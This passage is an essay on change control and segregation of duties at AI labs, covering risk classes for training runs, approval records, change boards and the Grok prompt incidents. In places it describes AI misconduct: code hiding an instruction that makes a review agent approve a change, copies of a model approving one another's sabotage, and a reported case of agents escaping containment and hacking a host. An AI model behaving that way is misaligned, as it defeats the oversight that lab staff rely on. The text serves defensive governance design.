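Expected capability is closer to what a lab worries about. Kaplan considers pretraining loss a good way to forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using it to set shared limits on AI development. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently. However, pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. The forecast will also usually come from the team that wants the run, and that team may be wrong even if it is honest. Anthropic learned from training results that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. A lab should therefore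 reclassify a run if its interim results beat the forecast, and pause it if the new class requires an approval that nobody has given.

New permissions and tools can make a model more dangerous without any training. Letting a coding agent start jobs on the lab's machines may require changing only one line in a settings file, which takes almost no compute. Such changes are easy to spot in the file, but agents get new tools all the time, and treating each one as high-risk would overwhelm the lab's reviewers. The lab could reserve the high-risk class for control over machines, money, weights or the permission system itself. Even then, permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read confidential files and post to the internet could leak those files.

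A request to remove a safeguard is a strong warning sign, particularly for a lab worried about insiders, because someone who wants to misuse a model will often need its safeguards off. But researchers also have good reasons to switch them off, for example to find out the worst a model can do. If they do this every week, senior approvers could approve a series of tests in one decision, limited to named testers and sealed machines. The criterion also has to cover weakening a safeguard, because an engineer could change a filter to block only the most obvious requests without removing it.

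The number of users is easy to count, and more users means more chances for misuse and more people affected by a fault. But it is probably the weakest of the six criteria for measuring catastrophic risk. A new model's first users are often a few employees, and one person with a copy of the weights can do more damage than a million people using the model through a chat interface. If having few users put a release in a low risk class, a lab could also release any model to 1% of its customers as a minor change and then expand. The lab should therefore class a release by the number of users it eventually plans to reach.

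The easier a change is to reverse, the more the lab can rely on catching mistakes later. Catching a mistake is little help once someone has published a model's weights. People tend to overestimate reversibility because they think of undoing the change and forget its effects. Switching off an agent doesn't bring back the files it deleted or the emails it sent. A harmful change that can be reversed also keeps doing harm until someone notices it.

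A lab might add a seventh criterion, AI's role in designing the run. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants any system for pacing AI development to account for how much AI contributes to building new models, alongside tests of finished models and of their ability to evade monitoring. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, published by the state in November 2026, that would let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. They would also require independent safety testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. If they became law, a lab could no longer choose to treat training as out of scope.

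### A class table for a lab

The proposed table below combines the six criteria, using illustrative thresholds. A request takes the highest class that any criterion gives it. It counts as standard only if it falls in the standard column on every row and follows a procedure the lab has already approved.

| Criterion | Standard | Ordinary | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Within the budget of a run that already has approval | Below 10^25 operations, counting linked runs | 10^25 operations or more, counting linked runs |
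| Expected capability | No new training beyond what already has approval | Within the range of models the lab has assessed | Could exceed that range, or add a dangerous skill |
| Permissions and tools | Nothing new | Tools that only read non-sensitive data or work in a sealed test system | Control over machines, money, weights or permissions |
| Safeguards | No change | A replacement that tests show to be at least as strong | Weaker or missing, even for a test |
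| Users | No new group | More users for a model already in release | First use of a new model, by staff or customers |
| Reversibility | Engineers have tested a quick way to undo it | Engineers can undo it within a day, with little harm meanwhile | Some of the effects are permanent |

Emergency changes have no column because they can belong to any of the three risk classes. The lab would mark an emergency change as urgent and record its risk class next to the mark.

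If each request takes the highest class it gets on any row, some harmless requests will count as high-risk, and the teams that make them will complain. The alternative is to give points for each criterion and add them up, but that makes little sense when one bad answer is enough to cause the harm. A request to publish a model's weights, for example, might get a moderate total because it uses no compute and removes no filters.

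### An invented lab with 6,000 changes a year

A hypothetical lab starts 4 frontier-scale and 30 mid-sized training runs a year. It also makes 6,000 production changes (changes to live systems, including model releases). These figures are not estimates for any real company.

| Class | Changes a year | Share | Rough frequency, with 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,800 | 80% | 19 a day |
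| Ordinary | 660 | 11% | 2 or 3 a day |
| High-risk | 60 | 1% | 1 a week |
| Emergency | 480 | 8% | 2 a day |

The training runs are in addition to these. All 4 frontier-scale runs are high-risk. The 30 mid-sized runs are ordinary by compute, but another criterion could move any of them into a higher risk class.

Senior people at this lab can carefully review 60 changes and a handful of runs a year, but not all 6,000 changes, which would mean 24 every working day. This approach depends on accurate sorting. If 1% of the standard changes are actually high-risk, 48 dangerous changes a year go through without individual review, almost as many as the 60 that get it. If the lab overcorrects and moves a tenth of the standard changes into the high-risk class, senior reviewers have 540 to examine instead of 60, and the dangerous ones will be harder to spot.

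### Three requests

An engineer at the invented lab wants to restart a training run after a machine failure, using the same code, data and settings. The request counts as standard because the lab has an approved procedure for such restarts and the scheduler can confirm that nothing has changed.

A product manager wants to offer another 50,000 customers a model that is already on sale. The model, its tools and its safeguards stay the same, and the lab can withdraw the new accounts within an hour. The request is ordinary because the only real change is the number of users.

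A researcher wants to train an existing model to carry out long hacking tasks on its own. The run is high-risk because it could add a dangerous skill, even though it would be ordinary by compute alone, at 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of California's threshold.

Now suppose that the lab, tired of reviewing small jobs, has violated its own risk table and pre-approved all "routine adjustments below 10^25 operations". The researcher files the hacking run under that heading. The run needs no further approval, and no independent tester looks at the plan, since standard changes don't require one. The scheduler finds a valid reference number and starts the job. When someone compares the scheduler's log with the tickets at the end of the month, the comparison doesn't reveal that one person launched a dangerous run alone, because every job has a matching ticket.

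The researcher may not have meant any harm. A company that treated changes to invoice layout as standard would have sent the faulty revenue program straight to the live system, whatever the developer intended. Laws have the same weakness. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

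The lab can reduce the danger by not letting requesters choose their own class. Software can set a minimum class from facts it can read directly, such as the size of the job, the model it starts from and the permissions requested. Anyone should be able to raise the class, but only someone outside the requester's team should be able to lower it, and they should give a written reason. Software can't determine a run's purpose as easily as its size, so a person should also review a random sample of standard changes each month. Whoever writes the pre-approved procedures decides which changes can go ahead without further review, so adding or widening a procedure should count as a high-risk change.

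## Separating those who build, approve and release

Once a lab has classified a request correctly, it has to segregate duties so that the person who wants the change can't also approve it and carry it out. This makes deliberate wrongdoing harder. It also catches honest mistakes, because one person's work is a check on another's, according to GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual*, a handbook for auditing US government systems.

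### Six duties in an accounting system

The invoice job at the subscription company involved six duties: requesting the change, writing it, approving it, releasing it, administering access to the systems and reviewing the logs. The table shows what could go wrong if one person held more than one of them.

| Duties held by one person | What that person could do to the revenue program |
|---|---|
| Requesting and approving | Have revenue counted early to reach a bonus target, with nobody else agreeing to it |
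| Writing and approving | Approve their own faulty or fraudulent code |
| Writing and releasing | Get approval for one version and install another |
| Approving and releasing | Install a colleague's code before the tests finish |
| Administering access, plus writing, approving or releasing | Grant themselves a missing permission, use it and then remove it |
| Reviewing logs, plus writing, releasing or administering access | Ignore or delete the entry that shows what they did |

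Some combinations of duties are less worrying. Many companies let a developer both request and write a change, since developers are often the first to notice a fault and someone else must still approve the fix. Companies also often make the same authority responsible for authorisation and later verification, according to *Implementing Segregation of Duties*, a guide from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors.

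Database administrators are among the riskiest people in the system because they can read, change or delete anything in the database. ISACA's *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Proper Segregation* (2012) therefore recommends isolating the role on the organisation chart, with no part in programming, security or computer operations. It also recommends having different people write and maintain a new program. Otherwise, someone who hid malicious code in the first version would later be the one reviewing it.

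The University of Toledo's internal audit guidance says that programmers should neither start nor approve changes to live data, which would include the price table. NNMC, a college in New Mexico, advises that the administrator password for development systems should not work on live ones.

### Release pipelines

A written policy against these combinations won't stop someone who is determined to break it, so many companies also enforce it in software. They use a release pipeline, a chain of tools that takes new code from the developer's machine to the live system:

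1. The company keeps its approved code on a protected branch, a copy that nobody can edit directly.
2. The developer edits a separate copy and asks to merge the changes into the protected branch.
3. The pipeline blocks the merge until someone other than the author approves it.
4. A release account installs the merged version. The account belongs to the pipeline, and no developer can log in to it.

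People can get around this separation in several ways. An author can add code after getting approval, so the pipeline should cancel an approval whenever the code changes. A reviewer can add a few lines to the author's request and then approve all of it, so the last person to edit the code shouldn't be its only approver. Administrators can often switch off the branch protection. The release account's instructions are stored in a file, and a developer who can edit that file without anyone else's approval can make the account install anything.

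A pipeline separates people for each change, rather than by department as in ISACA's organisation chart. Two engineers on the same team can review each other's work as long as neither approves their own. This suits DevOps, in which one team writes and runs the software. Segregation of duties should still apply there, according to ISACA's *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*. But the two engineers share a manager and a deadline, and collusion is presumably easier within a team than between departments. An executive who can give orders to both engineers is also a problem.

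### Compensating controls for small teams

A company with three IT staff can't assign each of six duties to a different person. A note to paragraph .42 of the PCAOB's AS 2201 says that a company with too few accounting staff to separate duties may use alternative controls, and that the auditor should evaluate whether they work. Auditors call an alternative control a compensating control when it reduces the risk from a missing control.

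Suppose the subscription company has only one developer, who also installs the releases. The live system could record every installation in a list that the developer can't edit and send it to the finance manager, who could pay an outside programmer to check each installation.

Under paragraph .68, a compensating control must be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that could be material. The $1.1 million error in the revenue program was material. An analyst who investigates only when monthly revenue is more than $2 million away from the forecast would miss it, so the analyst's check doesn't make up for the missing separation. With a tolerance of $200,000, the analyst would probably have caught it.

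ISACA recommends a thorough risk analysis before a company relies on compensating controls. At a lab, that analysis should start with whether the change can be undone, because many compensating controls are detective, meaning they catch problems only after they occur. Suppose two engineers maintain a filter for dangerous requests, and one is on leave. The other could reasonably release a small change alone if someone from another team reviews it the next morning and can restore the old version. If nobody can undo the change, the team should get an approver from another team before release or wait for the absent engineer to return.

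### The same duties at an AI lab

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* cites food, medical products and finance technology under Sarbanes-Oxley as precedents for multi-party review. It recommends "two-party control" for all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* reported a narrower measure, two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

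For a training run, the equivalent of writing code is preparing the configuration, which specifies the code, data, starting model and amount of compute. Releasing means starting the job on the scheduler. Staff can change a deployed model by replacing its weights, but three other parts are easier to alter:

- the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message
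- safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content
- access lists, which determine who can use a model and with which safeguards

| Duties held by one person | Training run | Change to a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting and approving | A team leader approves a high-risk run for their own project | A product manager approves their own request to relax a classifier that annoys customers |
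| Writing and approving | A researcher approves their own plan to train on hacking tasks | An engineer rewrites the system prompt and approves the new wording |
| Writing and releasing | A researcher gets approval for one dataset and starts the job with another | An engineer gets approval for a strict classifier and installs a looser one |
| Approving and releasing | An approver starts a colleague's run before the required safety tests finish | An approver puts a colleague's new prompt live before anyone tests it |
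| Administering access, plus writing, approving or releasing | An administrator raises their own compute limit, runs a job and lowers the limit again | An administrator adds their own name to the list of people who can use the model without safeguards |
| Reviewing logs, plus writing, releasing or administering access | A researcher deletes the record of a run | An administrator ignores their own name in the monthly check of the access list |

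COSO, whose framework most listed companies use, published guidance in February 2026 that supports much of this table. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* is mainly for organisations that use generative AI in their work. But COSO also wants companies to control access to models, prompts and fine-tuned versions, and to require documented approval for changes to them, as they would for any other IT asset. System prompts should have a version history and a plan for restoring the old version. This is sensible because one sentence in a system prompt can affect every answer the model gives.

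COSO gives the example of an AI agent that posts accounting entries automatically when its confidence exceeds a set threshold. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and staff check a sample of entries afterwards. A lab's safety classifier might have a similar threshold, blocking any request it scores above 0.5 for danger. Raising that figure to 0.9 is a tiny edit that could let through much of what it used to stop. COSO also recommends expiry dates for rules that suppress alerts. A lab could set them for exceptions to its classifiers, because an exception made for a week of testing can easily outlast the test.

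Access lists need slightly different treatment because adding a name to one grants permission. The administrator who enters the name is in effect the author of the change, so someone else, such as the person responsible for the model, should approve it.

### What is harder at a lab

A developer of accounting software doesn't need access to the live revenue program, but researchers need to start training runs, perhaps dozens of small ones a week. If every run needed a second person's approval, research would slow down and approvers would soon stop reading the requests. A lab could set a compute limit for each researcher in the scheduler and require a second person's approval only for runs that exceed it.

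If the limit were 500 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a researcher could use about 1.7 × 10^22 operations a day. Reaching 10^25, the level at which any run counts as high-risk in the proposed class table, would take 19 months. But the hacking run that one researcher wanted needed only 2 × 10^24 operations, which one person could finish in 116 days, or in 58 days with a colleague's login as well. The lab therefore also has to control which models small jobs can start from. Requiring a second approval to load the weights of its strongest models would still let researchers experiment freely on weaker ones.

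Finding a suitable second person can be difficult too. Under AS 2201, auditors check whether the person who performs a control has the authority and competence to do so. When auditors use other people's work, they also look for objectivity, and they shouldn't use the work of someone who badly lacks competence or objectivity, even if that person is strong in the other. At a lab, the only five people who understand a new training method may all be working on the run that uses it. The lab could split the approval between a researcher from another project, who would check that the configuration matches the request, and someone from the safety or security team, who would decide whether to allow the run. The researcher might miss a subtle trick, but a dishonest author would have to fool two people who don't depend on the project's success.

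The people who run the computing cluster can often alter both the machines and their logs. GAO tells auditors in its manual to consider whether staff who administer access can also change or delete the logs, or reconfigure the logging tools. Under a US government security standard, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, different people handle access control and audit functions. A lab could copy each log entry immediately to a store that another team runs. Cluster administrators could still stop the copying, so a gap in the entries should trigger an alert.

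### The Grok incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two failures of this kind within three months. Both involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, X users noticed that Grok's prompt, which xAI had left open to users, instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). The employee had thought it would help, and xAI reversed it after users complained. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture.

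Culture seems a weak explanation. Well-meaning new employees will sometimes make bad changes, and this employee could apparently both write an instruction and release it alone. Even though xAI fixed the prompt quickly, an auditor would worry that the next person to use that access might do something worse.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. Grok then repeatedly brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values. It also said someone had "circumvented" its existing code review process for prompt changes, which means at least one person could put a prompt live without going through that process.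 Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

xAI promised additional checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. The additional checks matter more, provided they closed the route that the person had used. Publishing the prompts is a detective control, much like the one that had already worked in February, when users spotted the instruction after it went live. It is reliable only if the live system loads the published file. If staff copy prompts to GitHub by hand, an insider can change the live prompt and leave the public copy as it was.

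Segregation of duties can stop one employee from choosing a chatbot's politics alone, but the company can still choose them through official decisions. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's instructions in July 2025 so that it would assume viewpoints from the media were biased, and that users accused the chatbot of leaning to the right.

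### Can an AI agent be the second person?

AI agents can write and review code, so a lab may want to accept an agent's approval in place of a second person's. Whether this is appropriate depends on how independent the agent is of the code's author and who is accountable for the agent's decision.

Suppose an engineer asks one agent to write a change and another to review it. The engineer instructs both agents and can rerun the reviewer until it approves. Only one person is involved, though the log shows two agents. The same is true if the engineer personally reviews what the agent wrote. COSO gives this as an example of human–AI collaboration, but the engineer directed the work and so counts as its author. The pipeline should therefore link every agent to the person who operates it, and reject an approval if the author and reviewer trace back to the same person.

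Using the same model to write and review code is a problem even when different people operate the agents. If each of two reviewers misses one fault in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if they are copies of one model and miss the same faults, one in ten gets through. A model that makes a mistake while writing code may well overlook it when reviewing. If a model had learned to sabotage its developers' work, its copies might well approve the sabotage. A different company's model is a better reviewer, though it may share some of the same weaknesses.

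An author can also attack the reviewer through prompt injection, by hiding in the code an instruction to approve the change. A human reviewer would find such a line suspicious, but an agent might obey it. The consulting firm Uniqus warns in *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) that a manipulated agent could follow fraudulent instructions while showing human reviewers a legitimate-looking log. It recommends giving each agent its own identity with strict limits on access. A review agent, for example, shouldn't be able to edit the code it reviews.

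Accountability is harder to arrange, because a company can't discipline or dismiss an agent. COSO recommends that every AI tool have a named owner who has the authority to change it and is responsible for its results. A lab could count an agent's approval as its owner's approval. If the safety team owns the review agent and nobody else can edit its instructions, the approval involves a second party. But the team has approved only the agent's rules and hasn't reviewed the particular change, so the arrangement is similar to a standard change.

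COSO accepts automated checks in release pipelines and suggests comparing the outputs of independent models, but where the impact is significant, it suggests separating AI assistance from the authoritative decision. It also distinguishes relying on AI from using it. If a manager approves an accounting entry using only an AI's output, the company is relying on the AI and must keep the evidence that auditors expect for any financial control, including the prompt and model version. If someone repeats the AI's work on at least a sample of entries, the company may need less evidence. By this standard, an approver who reads only an agent's summary of a training run is relying on the agent, and the lab should record that.

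Auditors give similar advice. ISACA recommends treating changes to AI models at least as rigorously as ordinary software changes and having a person review high-impact AI decisions. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* recommends matching the level of human review and segregation of duties to the risk of each use. A lab could have an AI agent with a separate owner check that standard changes follow their approved procedure and screen ordinary changes before a human approves them. For high-risk changes, the lab should require at least two people, the author and an independent approver, and treat any AI review as an extra check.

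## Approving a change, and keeping approval from becoming a formality

Segregation of duties requires a second person to approve a change before it goes live, but that person can click "approve" without reading the request. A rubber-stamp approval looks the same in the log as a careful one, so a company has to give approvers the information and time to find problems, and then check that they actually review the requests.

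### The change record

A change record is the file on one change, from the first request to the final result. At VCU Technology Services, the IT department of an American university, staff propose, analyse, review and vote on a change in a single change request. A sound record would contain:

- what will change, on which systems, and why
- what should stay the same
- the risk class, and who set it
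- the exact version of the code or settings
- the test results
- a plan for undoing the change
- who requested, wrote, approved and released it, and when
- objections, and how the requester answered them
- what happened after release

The second item is easy to forget. If the ticket in the invoice example had included a requirement that revenue figures not change, the tester would have had to check them, rather than just happening to think of checking them.

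*Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, a report by DORA, a research team now at Google Cloud, recommends keeping a list of all changes to live systems and who made each one, and logging each approval under the approver's own login. A company that already manages its code and settings in version control, which keeps every past version of a file, gets most of this automatically.

Staff should complete each part of the record as the work happens. Suppose the developer installs the new invoice program on Monday and the finance manager fills in the approval on Friday. By then the manager knows that no customer has complained, and will probably overestimate how confident they were beforehand. The manager also had no chance to stop the change. If staff can routinely write approvals late, a dishonest insider can do so to hide an unauthorised change. The software should therefore timestamp every entry,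 and people should correct mistakes by adding a new entry and leaving the old one visible.

### A model record for a large training run

The proposed record below is for one of the four frontier-scale runs the invented lab does each year, and its figures are illustrative. A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

| Field | Example entry | How the lab enforces it |
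|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Train a stronger coding model for testing. Use by staff or customers needs a separate approval. | The release tool refuses to deploy the model on this approval |
| Code, settings and starting weights | Fingerprints of the exact files | The scheduler refuses any other version |
| Compute ceiling | 3 × 10^25 operations, including restarts and linked runs | The scheduler stops the job at the ceiling |
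| Data | 14 named datasets, with fingerprints, and no examples of hacking | A reviewer inspects samples, and the scheduler checks the fingerprints |
| Expected capabilities | 60–70% on the lab's coding test, below 15% on its hacking test | The safety team tests a saved copy of the model every week |
| Stopping conditions | Pause if the coding score passes 75%, the hacking score reaches 15%, or monitoring fails for an hour | The scheduler pauses the job, and anyone on duty can do so too |
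| Access to the new weights | Six named people and two test systems | The storage system refuses everyone else |
| Named approvers | A researcher from another project, for the configuration, and the head of safety, for the decision to go ahead | The scheduler requires both logins |
| Expiry | Start within 30 days, finish within 60 days of starting | The scheduler cancels the approval |

With 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would reach its ceiling in about 43 days. If the team wants more compute, it has to ask the same two approvers again. DORA describes a similar automatic limit for ordinary software, which blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it.

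The team needs to state the expected capabilities in numbers, because otherwise almost any result can pass as roughly what it expected. The researcher from the other project could also write a forecast before seeing the team's. A large gap between the two would give the approvers something specific to ask about.

Stopping conditions should also be specific enough for software to check. With a vague condition such as "pause if the model seems dangerous", staff would have to argue about whether to pause in the middle of an expensive run, and those in favor would be seen as holding everyone up. Anyone on duty should be able to pause the run alone, because a pause costs some money but is easy to reverse. Restarting the run after a stopping condition has been met should require both approvers.

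Without an expiry date, an approval can become a standing permission. A team that waits six months to use it may have better algorithms by then, and the same compute could produce a much stronger model than the approvers had in mind.

### What auditors accept as proof of review

Financial auditors also have to work out whether a reviewer actually reviewed anything. One common form of review is the management review control. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines it as a knowledgeable person's review of aggregated figures or estimates that is precise enough to detect misstatements. For example, a finance manager might compare revenue with the forecast each month.

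In 2013 the PCAOB published Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11, on how to apply its standards to audits of internal control. The alert's topics include testing management review controls and the data and reports that IT systems generate, according to *PCAOB continues focus on audits of internal control over financial reporting* (Tysiac, 2013). Inspectors had found that many audit firms didn't adequately test whether management reviews worked.

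The PCAOB's first standard on these audits, which the SEC published in 2004 and AS 2201 has since replaced, already showed why a signature is weak evidence. It warned that an employee who had performed a control well in earlier years might have become "complacent, distracted" or otherwise ineffective. Auditors had to test a control more if it depended heavily on judgement. If a manager reviewed a monthly list of exceptions, the auditor had to check that the manager had dealt with each one appropriately and had evidence for the decision. The standard also treated what auditors saw for themselves, found in documents or confirmed by repeating the work as generally more persuasive than what other people told them.

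Suppose the subscription company's finance manager signs the December revenue report "reviewed, 4 January". The signature shows only that the manager signed. The auditor would learn much more from a file showing that the manager:

1. used a specific version of the report, after confirming that it included every sale
2. investigated any difference from the forecast above $200,000
3. found a difference of $1.1 million and asked the billing team about it
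4. rejected the first explanation, strong holiday sales, because the number of subscribers had barely changed
5. had the program corrected and checked the new figure

The auditor can apply the same $200,000 limit to the same report and see whether the same question comes up. An auditor of training runs could similarly give an old record to a qualified person who doesn't know the decision and compare that person's concerns with the approvers'.

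Fogarty and colleagues conducted 32 interviews, 24 with accounting staff at eight listed companies and eight with those companies' auditors. They recommend recording which information goes into a review, the steps the reviewer follows and what counts as a problem. Some companies also invite their auditors to watch the meetings where managers make these judgements. This is a good way to see whether anyone asks hard questions, although people probably ask more of them when an auditor is present.

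The companies complained that auditors wanted ever more detail about the data, the discussions and the reasoning, and that each new document led to more questions. They saw little benefit from the extra work. Eight companies is a small sample, and companies have an interest in less paperwork. But the complaint is plausible, because documenting a review leaves the reviewer less time to do it. A lab could ask approvers to record the questions they raised, the answers they got and anything that changed as a result, without requiring a transcript.

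### How a change advisory board works

Many companies send their riskier changes to a change advisory board. According to *Change Advisory Boards and Approvals*, a manual from the software company Serena, a change manager usually chairs the board. The other members include managers of IT services and sometimes customers or outside suppliers. They discuss each change's benefits, estimate the work it involves, check that there is a plan to undo it, and schedule it. They may consult senior management about changes with a very high impact.

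Uniandes' *How the CAB Process Works*, a guide on a Colombian university's help-desk site, describes what members do in the software:

1. They receive a notice that a change needs their approval.
2. They open the list of waiting requests.
3. They read the business reason, the plan for carrying out the change, the systems affected and any supporting documents.
4. They approve or reject the request, and the software notifies the requester.

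As soon as a member decides on one request, the next appears automatically. This is convenient, but it also makes it easy to rush through the list without considering each request carefully.

Some organisations decide at a meeting instead of on a form, because a form can't capture every worry. They treat a change as approved when no voting member has a concern left, so a member who says nothing has in effect agreed. Technical staff may attend to give advice, but they don't vote.

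### What UK regulators found

The evidence that boards catch bad changes is weak. In February 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published "Implementing Technology Change", a review of more than a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* gives an average of 35,000 changes per firm, which implies about 30 firms. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the FCA also examined 20,000 incidents that resulted from changes, sent out questionnaires and held workshops with staff.

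The FCA found that 1.6% of changes led to an incident, or 13,767 incidents. (This implies about 860,000 changes, so the rate may cover only part of the sample.) Major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board had not rejected any, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021).

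Most firms told the FCA that they were confident they could assess and approve major changes. Osborne Clarke's *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021) notes that the wider findings didn't support this confidence, and describes a tendency towards "rubber-stamping". The FCA suggested another explanation, that boards might work more like "flight control", mainly keeping changes from conflicting with one another.

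A 90% approval rate doesn't prove that a board is careless. If standard changes cause incidents at roughly the overall rate of 1.6%, then about 3% of major changes cause incidents. A board that could foresee every incident would then approve about 97% of major changes.

A board that never rejects anything is harder to excuse. If it approves 200 major changes and 3% cause incidents, it has let through all six bad ones. But members may have sent weak requests back for more work, or requesters may have withdrawn them before the meeting, and neither would count as a rejection.

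### What DORA found

DORA tested the usual argument for boards, that formal approval makes releases safer. In 2019 it surveyed almost 1,000 people about how their organisations approved changes and about the organisations' delivery performance, meaning how often they released software, how long a change took to reach users, how many changes caused failures and how quickly they restored service.

Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. Only 12% of respondents were low performers, so the difference is smaller than it may sound. For example, if half the respondents needed this kind of approval, about 17% of them would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be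 in the top group.

DORA also found no evidence that teams with formal approval had fewer failed changes. DORA suggests that approvals may increase failures, because teams that face a long wait release their work in bigger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. The survey data supported this explanation. The FCA's findings also fit it, since firms that released software more often tended to have fewer incidents.

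But DORA's survey has several limits:

- DORA asked about approval and performance at the same time, so it can't show which came first. A company may set up a board because its releases keep failing.
- It recruited people through email lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Most respondents probably knew about DevOps, and many may have disliked boards already.
- Two of the four performance measures are about speed. An extra approval takes time, so part of the link with low performance is there by design.
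- The statistical link between approvals and performance was weaker than most of the others in DORA's model (p < 0.05, where most had p < 0.001).
- A failure meant a worse service that staff had to repair. An unauthorised change that worked perfectly would not count.

The last limit matters most for a lab worried about insiders, because a secret training run that finishes on time counts as a success on all four measures. DORA agrees that no individual should control a process from end to end, but to prevent this it recommends a colleague's review with automatic tests over a board.

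### When a board is worth the delay

DORA's argument is persuasive for the thousands of small changes a lab makes each year. Engineers can release them in small pieces, watch what happens and undo mistakes. A colleague who knows the code is more likely to spot a fault than a manager who first sees the code at a meeting.

Unlike an ordinary software change, a frontier-scale training run can't be split into harmless pieces, so waiting for approval doesn't make the change much bigger. A week's review is short compared with months of preparation and training. If the run leads to stolen weights, the lab can't fix the problem with another release. Team members may also understand the code very well but be poor judges of whether the run should happen, since they have spent months preparing it.

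DORA's *Streamlining change approval* still recommends using boards to coordinate teams, improve the process and decide on trade-offs between speed and business risk. It also recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny, and warns that sending every change through the same approval leaves reviewers with too little attention for the difficult ones.

The invented lab's board meets for an hour a week, or 3,120 minutes a year. If it hears all 660 ordinary changes and all 60 high-risk ones, it has a little over four minutes for each, which is barely enough time to explain a change, let alone disagree with it. If it hears only the 60 high-risk changes and the 4 frontier-scale runs, it has about 49 minutes for each.

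The lab could divide the board's time less evenly. If each frontier-scale run got three hours, the board would still have 40 minutes for each high-risk change. One informed approver would handle each ordinary change outside the meeting. Larger companies need this sorting even more. O'Reilly's *Optimizing change management (phase 3)* notes that large organisations often have dozens or even hundreds of changes a day, far too many for a weekly meeting.

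The board should also leave the final decision with the approvers named in the record. If eight people decide together, each can assume someone else has checked the data. Under the model record, the researcher from another project is accountable for the configuration, and the head of safety is accountable for the decision to go ahead. The other members can question them and record objections.

### Why people approve without looking

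The simplest reason approval becomes a formality is that approvers see too many requests and get used to them turning out to be fine. If 97% of requests are harmless, someone who approves everything will be right 97% of the time and have more time for other work.

Approvers also defer to other people. The requester usually knows more about the change, and an approver may not want to ask a question that sounds ignorant. If the chief executive has already announced a launch date, objecting can feel like challenging the chief executive. A second approver may see the first one's name on the form and assume that the first has already reviewed the change carefully.

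Finally, people get blamed for delay more reliably than for approving something bad. If the 20,000 chips in the model record cost $2 an hour each, a day of waiting costs $960,000, and everybody can see the bill and who asked for more time. Nobody may ever know if the approver prevents a disaster. A bad run that the approver lets through will probably cause no visible harm, and any blame will fall on several people.

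A lab can reduce this pressure by including the review in the schedule. If the team has to submit its record ten working days before it reserves the chips, questions during those ten days don't leave expensive machines idle. The lab should also refuse by default any run that has no decision by the deadline, so that a busy approver can't approve a run by ignoring it.

Deference also makes a second reviewer less useful. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of bad changes. Out of 100 bad changes, the first reviewer lets 30 through. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second catches 21 of those 30, and 9 get through. If the second reviewer defers to the first or has similar blind spots, and so misses 80% of the 30, the second catches only 6, and 24 get through.

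The log would show two approvals in either case. To get closer to 9%, the lab could choose reviewers from different teams, give them different questions and have each record an opinion before seeing the other's. If both read only the requester's two-page summary, they will both miss whatever it leaves out.

### Review when AI writes the code

AI makes the volume problem worse because it speeds up writing more than reviewing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed, and the company reached it after ten months.

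By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Their total number had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

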